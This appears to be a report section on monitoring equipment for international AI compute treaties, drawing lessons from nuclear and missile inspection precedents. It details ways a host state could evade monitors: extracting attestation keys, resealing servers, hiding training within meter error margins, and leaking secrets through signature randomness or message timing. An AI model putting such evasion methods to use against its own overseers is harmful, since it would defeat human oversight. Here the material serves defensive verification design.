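The defender's bigger handicap is that after finding a flaw it must also write a patch, get it approved and carry it to every site, while the attacker only has to find the flaw. If both sides discover the same flaw on the same day and the repair takes six months to approve, the attacker has at least six months to use it. Defenders can use AI models to find flaws and write patches faster, but this doesn't shorten a 90-day test or prevent a host from asking for another meeting. AI probably helps the defender more before a device is approved and the attacker more afterwards.

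In a treaty between rivals, it is also unclear who the defender is. A host that finds a way to make the detector pass an item it should reject has a strong reason to keep quiet, as does an inspector that finds a way to make it leak secrets. Each side will report the flaws that hurt itself. This is less of a problem if both have the full code and equally good models, because each has a strong motive to look for the flaws the other would hide. If only one has a leading model, the two sides can no longer rely on this check. This is another reason for them to prefer a device simple enough for a weaker model, or a patient engineer, to examine.

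### Faster repairs without a weaker review

The most obvious remedy is to shorten the review when little has changed. Pepper and colleagues report a proposal to build software in modules that separate the proprietary calculations from the user interface, security functions and communications. The agency could then obtain and repair the other modules without seeing the company's secrets. The proposal was meant to save money, but it would also let the parties agree in advance that a fix to the communications module requires a new review of that module and its connections rather than the whole device.

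Pepper and colleagues noted that if the IAEA changed software itself, it would have to manage the versions, take responsibility for maintaining them and accept the risk that its copy would diverge from the supplier's. An attacker would also choose the faster approval route for a malicious change, especially one labelled urgent. The agency should therefore keep the second vulnerability review, even for small fixes, and save time elsewhere. For example, it could keep copies of each device running permanently at headquarters so that testing could begin the day a patch was written. It could also install an urgent fix at a few sites first, with extra visits, while the longer test continued.

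Replaceable hardware modules would help with flaws that software cannot repair. The IAEA already credits modular systems and redundancy for much of its equipment's reliability. If a detector's electronics sit on one board with a fixed connection to the sensor, the parties can approve a stock of new boards and swap them without recalibrating everything else. However, a host would probably insist on destroying any old board that had handled a warhead measurement. Each swap also gives someone a reason to open the machine, so the parties should make the swap together and draw the new board at random.

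To keep equipment from going unreviewed, its authorisation could expire after, say, three years unless an independent team had attacked it again with current tools. No expiry date could be short enough to keep up with a doubling time of 4.7 months, since three years is more than seven doublings. But an expiry date would force another review and ensure that its cost was budgeted before an emergency. That cost is a serious objection. The items in the IAEA's register cost over €259 million, and the agency already expects that from the late 2020s replacing its equipment will cost more than its members have usually contributed.

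An expiry date for approval would also help a host that wanted to stall. The host could object to the new version, let approval of the old one lapse and then argue that no authorised camera was available, much as Soviet officials held that CargoScan was not ready while missiles waited at the gate. The agreement should therefore specify what happens if a review runs late. Until the parties approve a replacement, the old device could stay in use, with its results given less weight, and the inspector could have the right to more visits.

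Much of this work could start before a treaty exists. Mayhew describes a trap in which governments that do not expect an agreement fund no work on verification, and then have nothing ready when an agreement becomes possible. His lesson from the Trilateral Initiative was that technical work should continue regardless. That still seems right, but a design approved early will become outdated while it waits for a treaty. Somebody would have to pay for testers to attack it again every year or two, even though no inspections would be using it yet.

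## Monitoring equipment proposed for AI data centres

No treaty yet requires monitoring equipment in AI data centres, but researchers have proposed many kinds, from cameras that inspectors could install within weeks to processors that nobody has built.

A large AI data centre holds thousands of specialised chips in racks of servers, joined by fast network links. Developers use the chips mainly for training and inference. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference runs the finished model to answer users.

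### What an agreement might check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives three examples of what inspectors might need to find out: where the chips are, whether the host is using known chips for a large training run, and whether a model submitted for safety tests is the real one. The last check is of little use if the host serves a different model to its users, so inspectors would also need to know which model is running.

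In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that the host confidentially report which large groups of chips it has and what it uses them for. The inspector would then have to establish that the declared work happened as described and followed the rules, that the declared data centres did no other large job, and that there are no hidden data centres. By "large" they mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

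A host that wanted to cheat would choose the method inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time, the host would build the hidden data centre, and the scheme as a whole would detect cheating only about 30% of the time.

### Chips that report on themselves

An AI chip could do much of the monitoring itself. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot checks the signature on its system software and blocks anything unapproved. The chip can also sign a statement about its identity and the software it is running, much as the IAEA's cameras sign their pictures. It signs with a private key that the chip's owner is not supposed to be able to read. This process, called remote attestation, lets an inspector check the statement from another country.

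A related feature, confidential computing, runs a program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment, which even the machine's owner should be unable to see into. The host could load its secret model there, and the inspector could load secret test questions. A program that both had read beforehand would then release only the score. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests using this technology with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. To show that users get the model that passed, the protected area would also have to confirm that the deployed weights are the ones tested.

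Chips could also certify training by signing a record of the code and data that went into a model. Open-source software can already produce a limited version of these certificates. Ensuring that the records are complete is harder, because a host could keep the certificates for permitted jobs and delete the one for a forbidden job. Baker and colleagues propose using secure boot to prevent a chip from running without keeping a record.

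Another option is to count the arithmetic a chip performs, usually in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its operations, memory accesses and power use. But engineers designed those counters for finding faults, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can access them. A more robust proposal is to scatter 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block has an allowance of computation, and the chip stops working properly if the allowance runs out before a new licence tops it up. At 40,000 transistors each, the blocks would take up about half a percent of an H100. Ansari doubts that blocks this small leave enough room for protection against side channels, and nobody has yet made a chip with them.

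A chip's location is easier to verify. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a private key and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A host that delays the reply only makes the chip seem farther away. According to a study cited by Ansari, a few dozen servers would be enough, and the system would cost under $1 million over several years. The system fails if someone extracts the private key, because an ordinary computer near the server could then sign replies on behalf of a chip on another continent.

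Only the chip's designer and manufacturer can build these features in, and at least one party to a treaty may distrust both. Baker and colleagues are pessimistic about the security of existing chips. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in confidential computing and related security hardware made by Intel and its rival AMD. Chip companies also compete on speed, and better security can make a chip slower or delay its release. A software patch cannot fix a flaw in the silicon. Replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips that Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 per chip.

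### The H20 accusation and the attacks of 2025

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful AI chip made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have location tracking, and claimed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It gave no technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and its security chief, David Reber, wrote that building in kill switches would be a gift to hackers.

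The accusation remains unproven, but a Chinese buyer had some reason to worry. A bill introduced in the US Senate that May would have required exported AI chips to verify their location. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays. Treaty proposals include the same functions, and some go further. Ansari describes a licensing scheme in which a chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired. A host would want to know who could withhold the next licence and how that would affect its hospitals and banks.

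Designers could reduce this fear by separating reporting from control. Baker and colleagues suggest that a few of the host's own chips could issue the licences while the inspector only watched. The inspector would learn how many chips were running but could not switch any off. Another proposal would let a group of governments refuse a licence only if most or all of them agreed, though nobody has designed such a system in detail.

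In October 2025 several academic teams published attacks that gave inspectors less reason to trust attestation. In these attacks, someone with physical access to a server puts an inexpensive device between its processor and its memory. In one of them, TEE.fail, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and elsewhere used less than $1,000 of equipment to recover the keys that protected areas on recent Intel and AMD processors use to sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can produce a valid attestation for software that is not running in a protected area. The attack also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies on the server's main processor.

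Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks of this type. That is reasonable for cloud customers, who mainly worry about other customers and remote intruders, but treaty inspectors need protection against physical attacks because the party they are inspecting owns the building and has access to the hardware.

Ansari argues that physical attacks matter less than they seem to, because a state cannot open and edit thousands of chips one by one. Treaty hardware would only need to show evidence of tampering, as IAEA seals are meant to. This argument is convincing for a large secret training run, which needs thousands of chips. But a host that wants to fake the result of a safety test might need to compromise only one machine of its choice.

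### A guard around the chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would instead leave the AI chip as it is and put a separate "guarantee processor" between it and the rest of the data centre. This processor shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitors the instructions and data that go in and out. It can count operations, save snapshots of the chip's memory and record digital fingerprints of the training data. It releases only signed statements, for example that a model took less than an agreed amount of computation. If someone opens the enclosure, the processor erases its keys and may also permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

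Some versions would also block forbidden work, which raises the H20 problem again. FlexHEG's designers think fully automatic enforcement is unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as violating their sovereignty.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider who could build such a device. Adapting existing security chips would be quickest, but their makers designed them to resist commercial threats. The parties could instead design a new one together and justify every choice to each other.

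Two states that cannot work together closely could each supply a guarantee processor. Every signal would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would be useless unless the other had the same one. Aarne and Petrie suggest that this might raise the overhead from about 5% of the chip's cost to about 10%. A third country could trust the device as long as it believed that the two rivals were not colluding.

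This is an attractive answer to who builds the equipment, but either side could shut down the other's chips by making its own processor give a different output. Comparing the outputs also would not reveal a processor that leaked information through the timing of its signals. The component that compares them needs an enclosure both sides trust, and Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc.

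Both sides would then watch the factory. Cameras and resident staff from each bloc would oversee production, and an independent party would test every processor. Inspectors would also take a random sample of perhaps one finished device in a thousand and examine its chips in detail. If p is the fraction sampled and n the number of altered devices, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

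With a thousand altered devices and a sample of one in a thousand, the chance of catching at least one is 63%, provided that the laboratory can recognise the alteration. Sampling is therefore a fair protection against a secret training run on thousands of altered devices. Aarne and Petrie point out that stealing a model may require compromising only one device. The chance of catching a single device is one in a thousand, so sampling gives almost no protection against such a theft.

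As of April 2026, according to Ansari, nobody had fabricated the FlexHEG design or tested it against physical attack. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. FlexHEG's designers said that high physical security could take several years and that early versions might have to compromise on it. Nobody has published how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip down. The known funding is small for the task. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and a further $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for hardware mechanisms more generally.

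### Reading the traffic and repeating the work

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data, so another way to learn what they are doing is to monitor that traffic. A network tap copies some of the data passing between racks, servers or individual chips and logs a random sample. Software then checks whether the logged traffic fits the work the host declared.

A tap between racks is fairly easy to add, but it misses whatever happens inside a rack. Tapping every link between chips would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre, some of which comes in the same package as the chip. The inspector cannot read encrypted traffic unless the host shares the key. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from the traffic alone that a group of chips did only the declared job.

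The host also has reason to worry about taps, since American technicians reportedly hid antennas in similar equipment in Iraq. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides use the same simple, published design and that the host be allowed to scan each device and take some apart. The taps would have no internet connection, and the host would limit how much data could leave them.

The inspector can check the logs and declarations by repeating some of the work. During training, the host saves the model's weights at regular intervals, together with a record of the data used in between. The inspector picks an interval at random, loads the weights from its start, repeats the training on the recorded data and compares the result with the weights the host saved at the end. For inference, the inspector gives the declared model a recorded question and checks that its answer matches the recorded one.

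A few hundred random checks would probably catch a host that falsified 1% of its declared intervals. The chance that 300 checks all miss the false intervals is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, however large the data centre is. But the checks only test work that the host has declared, so they would miss a secret job. The results also match only approximately, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently on a second run. A host might even construct a convincing record of training that never took place. Researchers have proposed further tests to catch such fakes, but Baker and colleagues still list detecting them as an open problem.

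To repeat the host's work, the inspector needs the actual weights and data, which are among the most valuable secrets an AI company has. The usual proposal is to use a small computing facility that both sides trust, which acts as a room-sized information barrier. The inspector supplies and operates the computers so that it can trust the result. The host controls the surrounding room to protect its secrets. It blocks radio signals, searches people as they leave and lets out only a short result.

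Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order", and nobody seems to have built one for this purpose. Choosing its chips is also difficult, because the inspector would like to use the same type as the host, but that type may contain a backdoor. Imitating the chip in software would avoid the backdoor, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues said it would cost roughly 10,000 times as much. A more practical check is to have the host convert its code to run on the inspector's own chips and see whether the results are close to those from the host's chips.

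### Power meters and slow cables

Sensors that measure power, heat or electromagnetic emissions reveal much less than a network tap, so a host can accept them more easily. They are also simple to build and fit to existing equipment. Training BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. An ordinary meter would detect that load, but inspectors could not tell from its readings whether the computers were training a model or running a climate simulation.

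Software can recognise AI training more accurately when it combines several measurements. In one study, it reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using data such as power and network use. The setting was cooperative, however, and nobody has systematically tested the software against a host that disguises its work.

Baker and colleagues would instead use the sensors to check that the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did. If the meters show that the chips were busy for a million hours but the declared jobs account for only 700,000, the host would have to explain the difference. A host could evade this check by exaggerating what its permitted jobs needed. It might declare that a job took 10,000 chips for a month when 8,000 would have been enough, and use the other 2,000 for something else. All 10,000 would be busy and the totals would agree. The inspector therefore needs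 a good estimate of how efficiently the job could have run, and making such estimates is another unsolved problem.

In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 5% margin of error could hide the work of 5,000 chips. Running that many for several months is large-scale use by Baker and colleagues' definition. The sensors are therefore better at ruling out violations that use half a data centre than those that use a single aisle.

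Physically limiting the network could avoid some of this guesswork. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and a very slow connection to the outside. The chips could still run a finished model, because sending text to and from users takes little bandwidth. Training across many groups would be slow because the groups would have to exchange updates to the whole model. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code.

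The limit is becoming less effective as developers learn to train with less communication. Ansari cites a training run called INTELLECT-1, whose computers synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Suppose each group of computers had to send 20 gigabytes at every synchronisation, enough for a model with ten billion weights at two bytes each. To keep to that schedule, each group would need to send about 9 megabytes a second, which many home internet connections can manage. A cap of 1 megabyte a second would stretch each exchange to more than five and a half hours. This would still slow a cheat considerably, but better compression would shorten the delay.

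### Cameras, seals and people

The simplest equipment is the closest to ready. Inspectors could visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody removes any. Data centres already have security cameras, but the inspectors' cameras would need to be tamper-evident, like the IAEA's. Seals on the server cases could show whether anyone had opened them, although seals have the weaknesses that Johnston's team found. Inspectors could also compare the building with its plans during construction, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants, to check for hidden rooms.

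A resident inspector can tell whether a rack is still there but not what it is computing. For that, the host's employees may be a better source than installed equipment. Baker and colleagues propose that employees should be able to read some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person. A single frontier model has many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini.

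However, a state could restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched team, and AI systems may soon do much of the work that now takes hundreds of engineers. Technicians would still have to build and maintain the data centre, but they might not know what ran inside it.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues combine all this into six layers: security features in chips, network taps, analogue sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to cover all four of the inspector's checks by itself, so that the others provide backup. The three technical layers would do so roughly like this:

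| What the inspector checks | Features in the chip | Network taps | Analogue sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared work happened as described | Signed certificates | Traffic matches the declaration | Repeating random samples |
| Declared work follows the rules | Tests inside the chip's protected area | Tests on separate trusted chips | Tests on separate trusted chips |
| Known data centres did no other large job | Complete set of certificates | No unexplained traffic | Power use matches declared work |
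| No hidden data centres | Chips that refuse forbidden work | Locked server enclosures | Tracking chips from the factory |

The bottom row is the weakest. Taps and power meters cannot monitor a building where nobody has installed them, so the layers that use them must rely on other methods there. Those methods work best on new chips, and a state may already have a stock of older ones. Two of the technical layers also rely on the same trusted chips to test whether the declared work follows the rules, so the six layers are not fully independent of one another.

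The human layers help most here, because a state that wants to defeat a chip's security needs people to find the flaw, alter the hardware or swap a design at the factory, and any of them might reveal it. Baker and colleagues think the human layers could be used at short notice, but that the technical layers will probably remain possible to evade until research advances substantially. They propose starting with prototypes and pilot projects, then having the best available attackers try to break them before manufacturing in quantity.

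### A draft treaty and the time it would need

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

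Enforcing these limits demands much more of the equipment than detecting the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues discuss. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the 5,000 chips that the power meter's margin of error could conceal would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six days. Sixteen chips would need about five years to reach that total, so the limit on unmonitored groups achieves its main purpose. But the same 16 could pass 10²² FLOP in 18 days with no inspector present. Several small groups could also share the work. According to one analysis that Ansari cites, someone could in theory disguise the training of BLOOM as 58 separate runs of 10²² FLOP each.

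The ceiling would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that now takes nine times as much computation. The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods. Sensors cannot detect this research, so the draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Its drafters accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

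Under the draft, monitoring would start before new chips are ready. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first, and tamper-resistant features in the chips would later replace some of their visits. Ansari's survey of 20 mechanisms supports that order. Ansari rates each mechanism on how close it is to use and how well it suits different kinds of agreement. For a treaty among many states, the core mechanisms are metering inside chips, proof of training, FlexHEG, hardware off-switches, physical inspection and control of the chip supply chain. Inspection is ready now and supply chain control is partly ready, but the other four still need research. The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, though Baker and colleagues reach a similar view of the technical layers.

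Ansari adopts an earlier estimate that chip-based mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work had started in earnest in 2026, they would be in general use between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari thinks that such features can be imposed only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that this concentration could end by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. Those dates are little more than informed guesses, but if the pessimistic one is right, only the fastest development would be in time.

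Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful because inspectors with enough access can often do without the missing technology. Such access works well for counting chips and checking cables. But without trusted equipment, inspectors would have to see the code, the data or the model to find out what the chips are computing, and the host has the most reason to keep these secret.

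## What AI compute monitoring would need from these precedents

Nobody has yet installed a rival state's monitoring equipment in an AI data centre, so the best evidence about what could go wrong comes from monitoring missiles, factories and nuclear material.

| Case | What the host feared | What the inspector feared | What went wrong | What repaired it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner at Votkinsk | Images of the missile's motor, kept on tape | Banned SS-20s leaving as permitted SS-25s | Objections about tapes, procedures and safety came up only when scanning was about to start | Five days of talks between experts; inspectors looked inside a canister in the meantime |
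| UN cameras in Iraq | Spying under cover of inspection | Hidden weapons work | American technicians reportedly hid antennas in the relay stations | Nothing in time; the next UN body had its own technical division |
| Warhead detectors | Loss of weapon designs | A hidden switch or a fake warhead | No machine has satisfied both sides | Nothing yet; researchers propose simpler electronics and zero-knowledge methods |
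| Seals | Unfamiliar electronics beside a warhead | An opening that leaves no sign | A Los Alamos team defeated all 244 designs it tried | Newer seals, backed by cameras and fresh measurements |
| IAEA cameras in Iran | Pictures that could help saboteurs or bombers | Centrifuges that nobody had counted | Iran withheld recordings and removed cameras | New cameras, which could not fill the gap |
| IAEA files | Leaks to enemies | Hosts learning its questions in advance | Iran obtained confidential agency documents | No known repair |

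At Votkinsk, in Iraq and in Iran, the equipment itself seems to have worked. Better chips would not have prevented the problems, which came from procedures the parties had not settled, from the people who serviced the equipment, and from a host that kept the recordings.

Votkinsk is the only case that the parties resolved within weeks. Both governments wanted the treaty to survive, and the inspectors had another way to identify a missile while the experts argued about the scanner.

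### Eight requirements

An agreement to monitor AI computing could take these rules from the older cases:

1. Agree in advance what the equipment records, where the recordings stay and who may see them. The Soviet side raised magnetic tape only after the Americans had installed the scanner.
2. Keep suppliers and maintenance staff under joint watch for as long as the equipment runs. In Iraq, the reported spies were the people who serviced the radio links.
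3. Let both sides take apart identical units that they choose themselves. The IAEA offered Iran a sample camera of its own choosing, which could tell Iran little about the cameras in its plants.
4. Release as few bits as the check allows. AVNG, the Russian-built plutonium detector, showed three lights and kept the spectrum to itself.
5. Expect any single seal to fail, and put a different kind of check behind it. The Los Alamos team's results leave little choice.
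6. Protect the collected data at the inspector's headquarters as well as at the site. Iran got hold of questions that IAEA inspectors had not yet asked.
7. Approve a fast route for repairs before anything breaks. The IAEA's standard test for unattended equipment takes 90 days.
8. Fix what inspectors may do while the equipment is in dispute. At Votkinsk they could have the canister opened.

Some of these rules conflict. Every quick repair gives a technician a reason to open the machine, and the builders of the American warhead detectors found that a monitor is hard to fix when it releases almost no information.

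### A data centre with 10,000 chips

Suppose a treaty covers a data centre with 10,000 AI chips, eight in each of its 1,250 servers. A network tap on each server copies a sample of its traffic to a recorder in a locked room. In the same room, the inspectors' computer compares the sample with the host's declaration and sends the result to their headquarters over a single line. Inspectors also seal the servers, meter the power and point cameras at the aisles.

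Counting the chips is the easy part. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives a formula for how many an inspector has to examine. For a single visit it is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − M/N)

where N is the number of chips, M is the number missing or altered, and p is the chance of finding at least one of those. If the host has removed 500 of the 10,000, checking 45 randomly chosen chips gives a 90% chance of noticing. If it has removed 100, the inspector needs to check 230, which is still a few days' work at most.

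Keeping the servers sealed is harder, because data centres need constant maintenance. If 5% of the chips need replacing each year, technicians will open sealed servers about ten times a week. Watching every repair would require resident inspectors. That is a lot to ask of a company, though up to 30 Americans lived at Votkinsk for a similar purpose.

If inspectors notice one in ten secretly resealed servers, and each attempt carries a separate risk, a host that opens 63 servers, enough to reach about 500 chips, has a 99.9% chance of being caught, while a host that opens only one has a 10% chance. If inspectors cannot detect the resealing method at all, the host can use it on every server. Detection would then depend on the cameras and power meters, but a 5% margin of error in a meter could hide the work of 500 chips.

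For the taps, the parties might order 1,500 identical units. Each side would pick 75 at random to take apart, 1,250 would go into use, and 100 would stay under joint seal as spares. If the host has altered 50 taps, enough to hide the work of 400 chips, the inspector has a 93% chance of picking at least one of them. But an inspector that wants to steal the host's model may need only one altered tap, and the host has a 5% chance of picking it. Even with laboratories that detect every alteration, random checks protect the inspector much better than the host, so the host also needs a defence that works when one of the taps leaks.

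Repairs have to be quick because the chips could reach a treaty limit within days. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, they would together perform about 3.5 × 10²³ a day. They would reach the 10²⁴ ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty in just under three days, and could perform about 31 times the ceiling during a 90-day equipment test. When a tap breaks, the parties would do better to install an approved spare the same day and argue about the fault afterwards.

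If the same flaw affects every tap, spares don't help, and the parties need an equivalent of the open canister. They could, for example, unplug the fast cables between groups of servers, which Scher and Thiergart discuss as a permanent limit. This would mainly slow large training runs, and the inspectors would learn only that the cables were out.

Switching off the whole site would be more certain but much more expensive, costing the host $480,000 a day at $2 per chip per hour. The host might also suspect the inspector of disputing the equipment just to slow down the host's work. The treaty could limit how often inspectors can demand a shutdown, as the INF Treaty limited inspectors to eight canister openings a year.

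### How much could leave through the monitor

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte. A 1-gigabit link could carry it out in 8,000 seconds, which is about 2.2 hours. A monitor limited to 1,000 bits a day would need 8 billion days. The same division for other secrets gives very different results:

| Secret | Size in bits | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1,000 bits a day | At 1 bit a day |
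|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a trillion 8-bit parameters | 8 trillion | 2.2 hours | 22 million years | 22 billion years |
| Small model with 10 billion 4-bit parameters | 40 billion | 40 seconds | 110,000 years | 110 million years |
| Training method described in 2,000 characters | 16,000 | Under a millisecond | 16 days | 44 years |
| Encryption key | 256 | Under a millisecond | 6 hours | 256 days |

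The large model is so big that even a loose bandwidth limit protects it. Copying it out at 85 kilobits per second would take three years, and by then it would probably be out of date. Copying out the small model at that rate would take only five and a half days, which is some reason to set a lower limit.

No practical limit on message volume protects short secrets. A page of notes on how to train a better model may be worth more to a rival than the model, and it would fit into 16 days of messages. A stolen key could unlock an encrypted copy of the model that a thief had already taken by another route. Cutting the limit to 100 bits a day would only delay the loss of the key until the third day.

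Controlling what the bits mean helps more. Suppose the daily message contains a one-bit verdict, a 256-bit fingerprint of that day's recording and a signature of about 400 bits. The fingerprint prevents the host from swapping the recording later. A doctored monitor could send an encryption key in place of the fingerprint, and nobody could tell by looking, because both resemble random digits. But the recording is on the host's premises, so the host can compute the fingerprint independently and hold back any message that does not match. This check would show the host which traffic the taps had sampled, but that does little harm if the sampling is random and the host sees it only afterwards.

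The signature could also carry a hidden message. Some signature methods use a fresh random number each time, which a doctored monitor could set to encode information. The parties should instead use a method that allows only one valid signature for a given text. If the monitor can send a message at any second of the day, the sending time can carry another 16 bits, so the monitor should always send at the same time.

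A doctored monitor could still leak a secret through its pass-or-fail verdicts, but each false fail would prompt an inspection, and leaking a typical 256-bit key would take about 128 false fails. The gate that enforces these limits has to do little more than compare short numbers and keep time, so the parties could build it from parts nearly as simple as those in Kütt and Glaser's Apple IIe detector. The host could block a message but not forge one, and the treaty could treat a missing message as grounds for the fallback.

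The gate controls only data sent over the line, so someone could still carry data out on a storage device. Ansari cites research suggesting that the size of frontier models may make unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect, but a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte. Any equipment that has stored traffic should therefore stay in the building, just as a detector that has measured a warhead stays with its host.

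The recordings should stay there too, under two locks, because they may contain pieces of the model. The inspector then risks being denied them, as happened when Iran refused to hand over its recordings. The treaty should therefore set a date for reviewing and then erasing each recording, and count a missing recording as a failed check.

### How data centres differ from missiles and uranium

Enriching uranium scatters tiny particles, which the IAEA later found at three suspected sites in Iran. Computation leaves nothing comparable. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted from forbidden work, and calls for monitors that watch computations in real time. Some evidence survives, such as electricity bills and the finished model, but a host can hide a file much more easily than an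 enrichment plant.

A gap in monitoring would be much worse for AI compute than for uranium, because computation leaves no physical traces to measure afterwards. Inspectors who returned to Iran could at least weigh the uranium, but in a data centre they would have to assume that the chips had run at full speed, on the worst workload the evidence allowed, for as long as the monitor was off.

Monitors also have to keep up with the chips' data traffic. Kütt and Glaser's detector handles about 2,000 events a second, while an Nvidia H100 can exchange up to 900 billion bytes a second with neighbouring chips. A tap that follows this traffic needs fairly modern electronics, and *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* notes that nobody can yet do a complete physical inspection of such digital hardware. The host can accept a tap it does not fully understand if all the tap's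 output has to pass through a gate it does understand. The gate does not protect the inspector, because a tap with a hidden switch would feed false evidence to everything behind it. Rerunning samples of the declared work would not reveal a job that the tap had left out.

A new generation of chips may need a new tap. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate that AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures from 1997 still largely hold. CargoScan alone took 22 months to come into use, nearly as long as the slowest AI cycle in that estimate.

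The problem of protecting commercial secrets is less new. According to Baker, Japan pressed for especially strict rules on what IAEA inspectors could disclose. Other states worried that safeguards would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear powers volunteered to accept safeguards on their own civilian plants. The United States and China could similarly volunteer to have their data centres monitored. But one AI model may both serve paying customers and help an army find flaws in an enemy's networks, so a single leak could do both commercial and military damage.

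Inspectors might take secrets to a competitor by going to work for it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. Someone who had spent three years inside rival data centres would be an attractive hire to these companies.

AI compute monitoring would also run continuously, whereas a warhead inspection team can take a day to discuss one odd measurement. If 1,250 taps each reported once a day and one report in a thousand was a false alarm, the inspector would receive more than 450 false alarms a year. The on-site computer would therefore have to combine the taps' results into one verdict, which would also help keep its output within the limit.

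Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual computing activity to trigger inspections automatically, because states are often reluctant to accuse a violator with a powerful ally. This is a sensible way around that reluctance, but it makes the false alarm rate matter even more, since every false alarm would trigger an inspection.

### Whether the nuclear record transfers

Mauricio Baker, who later led the study of six verification layers, did the research for his 2023 report mainly as a contractor for OpenAI. For each likely objection to chip-based monitoring, he looks for a nuclear agreement that faced an equally difficult problem and still worked. Washington and Moscow told each other where their missile bases were, which is a precedent for states that may not want to reveal where their data centres are. States also let the IAEA put cameras near sensitive centrifuge designs, a precedent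 for companies that may not want inspectors near their secrets.

Baker concludes that, with preparation, the foreseeable problems would be no harder than those nuclear arms control has managed. Part of this substantial preparation would be developing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing what they compute. Governments would also have to set up a first, incomplete monitoring system that they could expand quickly once they had the political will.

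In Baker's account, the strongest nuclear monitoring system of each type had no known major failure, although weaker IAEA safeguards missed secret programmes in several countries, including one in Iraq that operated next to declared facilities. Baker admits that the US–Russian systems were never really tested, because neither country is widely thought to have tried to keep far more weapons than it was allowed.

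Baker quotes the IAEA as reporting in 1998 that nobody had substantiated a leak of safeguards information, but the agency has since said that it has conclusive evidence that Iran collected its confidential documents.

Baker's estimate of how many chips inspectors must examine depends heavily on the size of the violation they need to catch. If the world has 2.5 billion chips and a violation ties up 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips annually. Baker estimates that the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year, besides its seals, so that seems feasible. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. By the same formula, catching the diversion of 16 chips would take about 360 million examinations, or 1.4 million if the world had only 10 million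 chips. Inspectors would have to rely on tracking chips from the factory, because random checks would be impractical.

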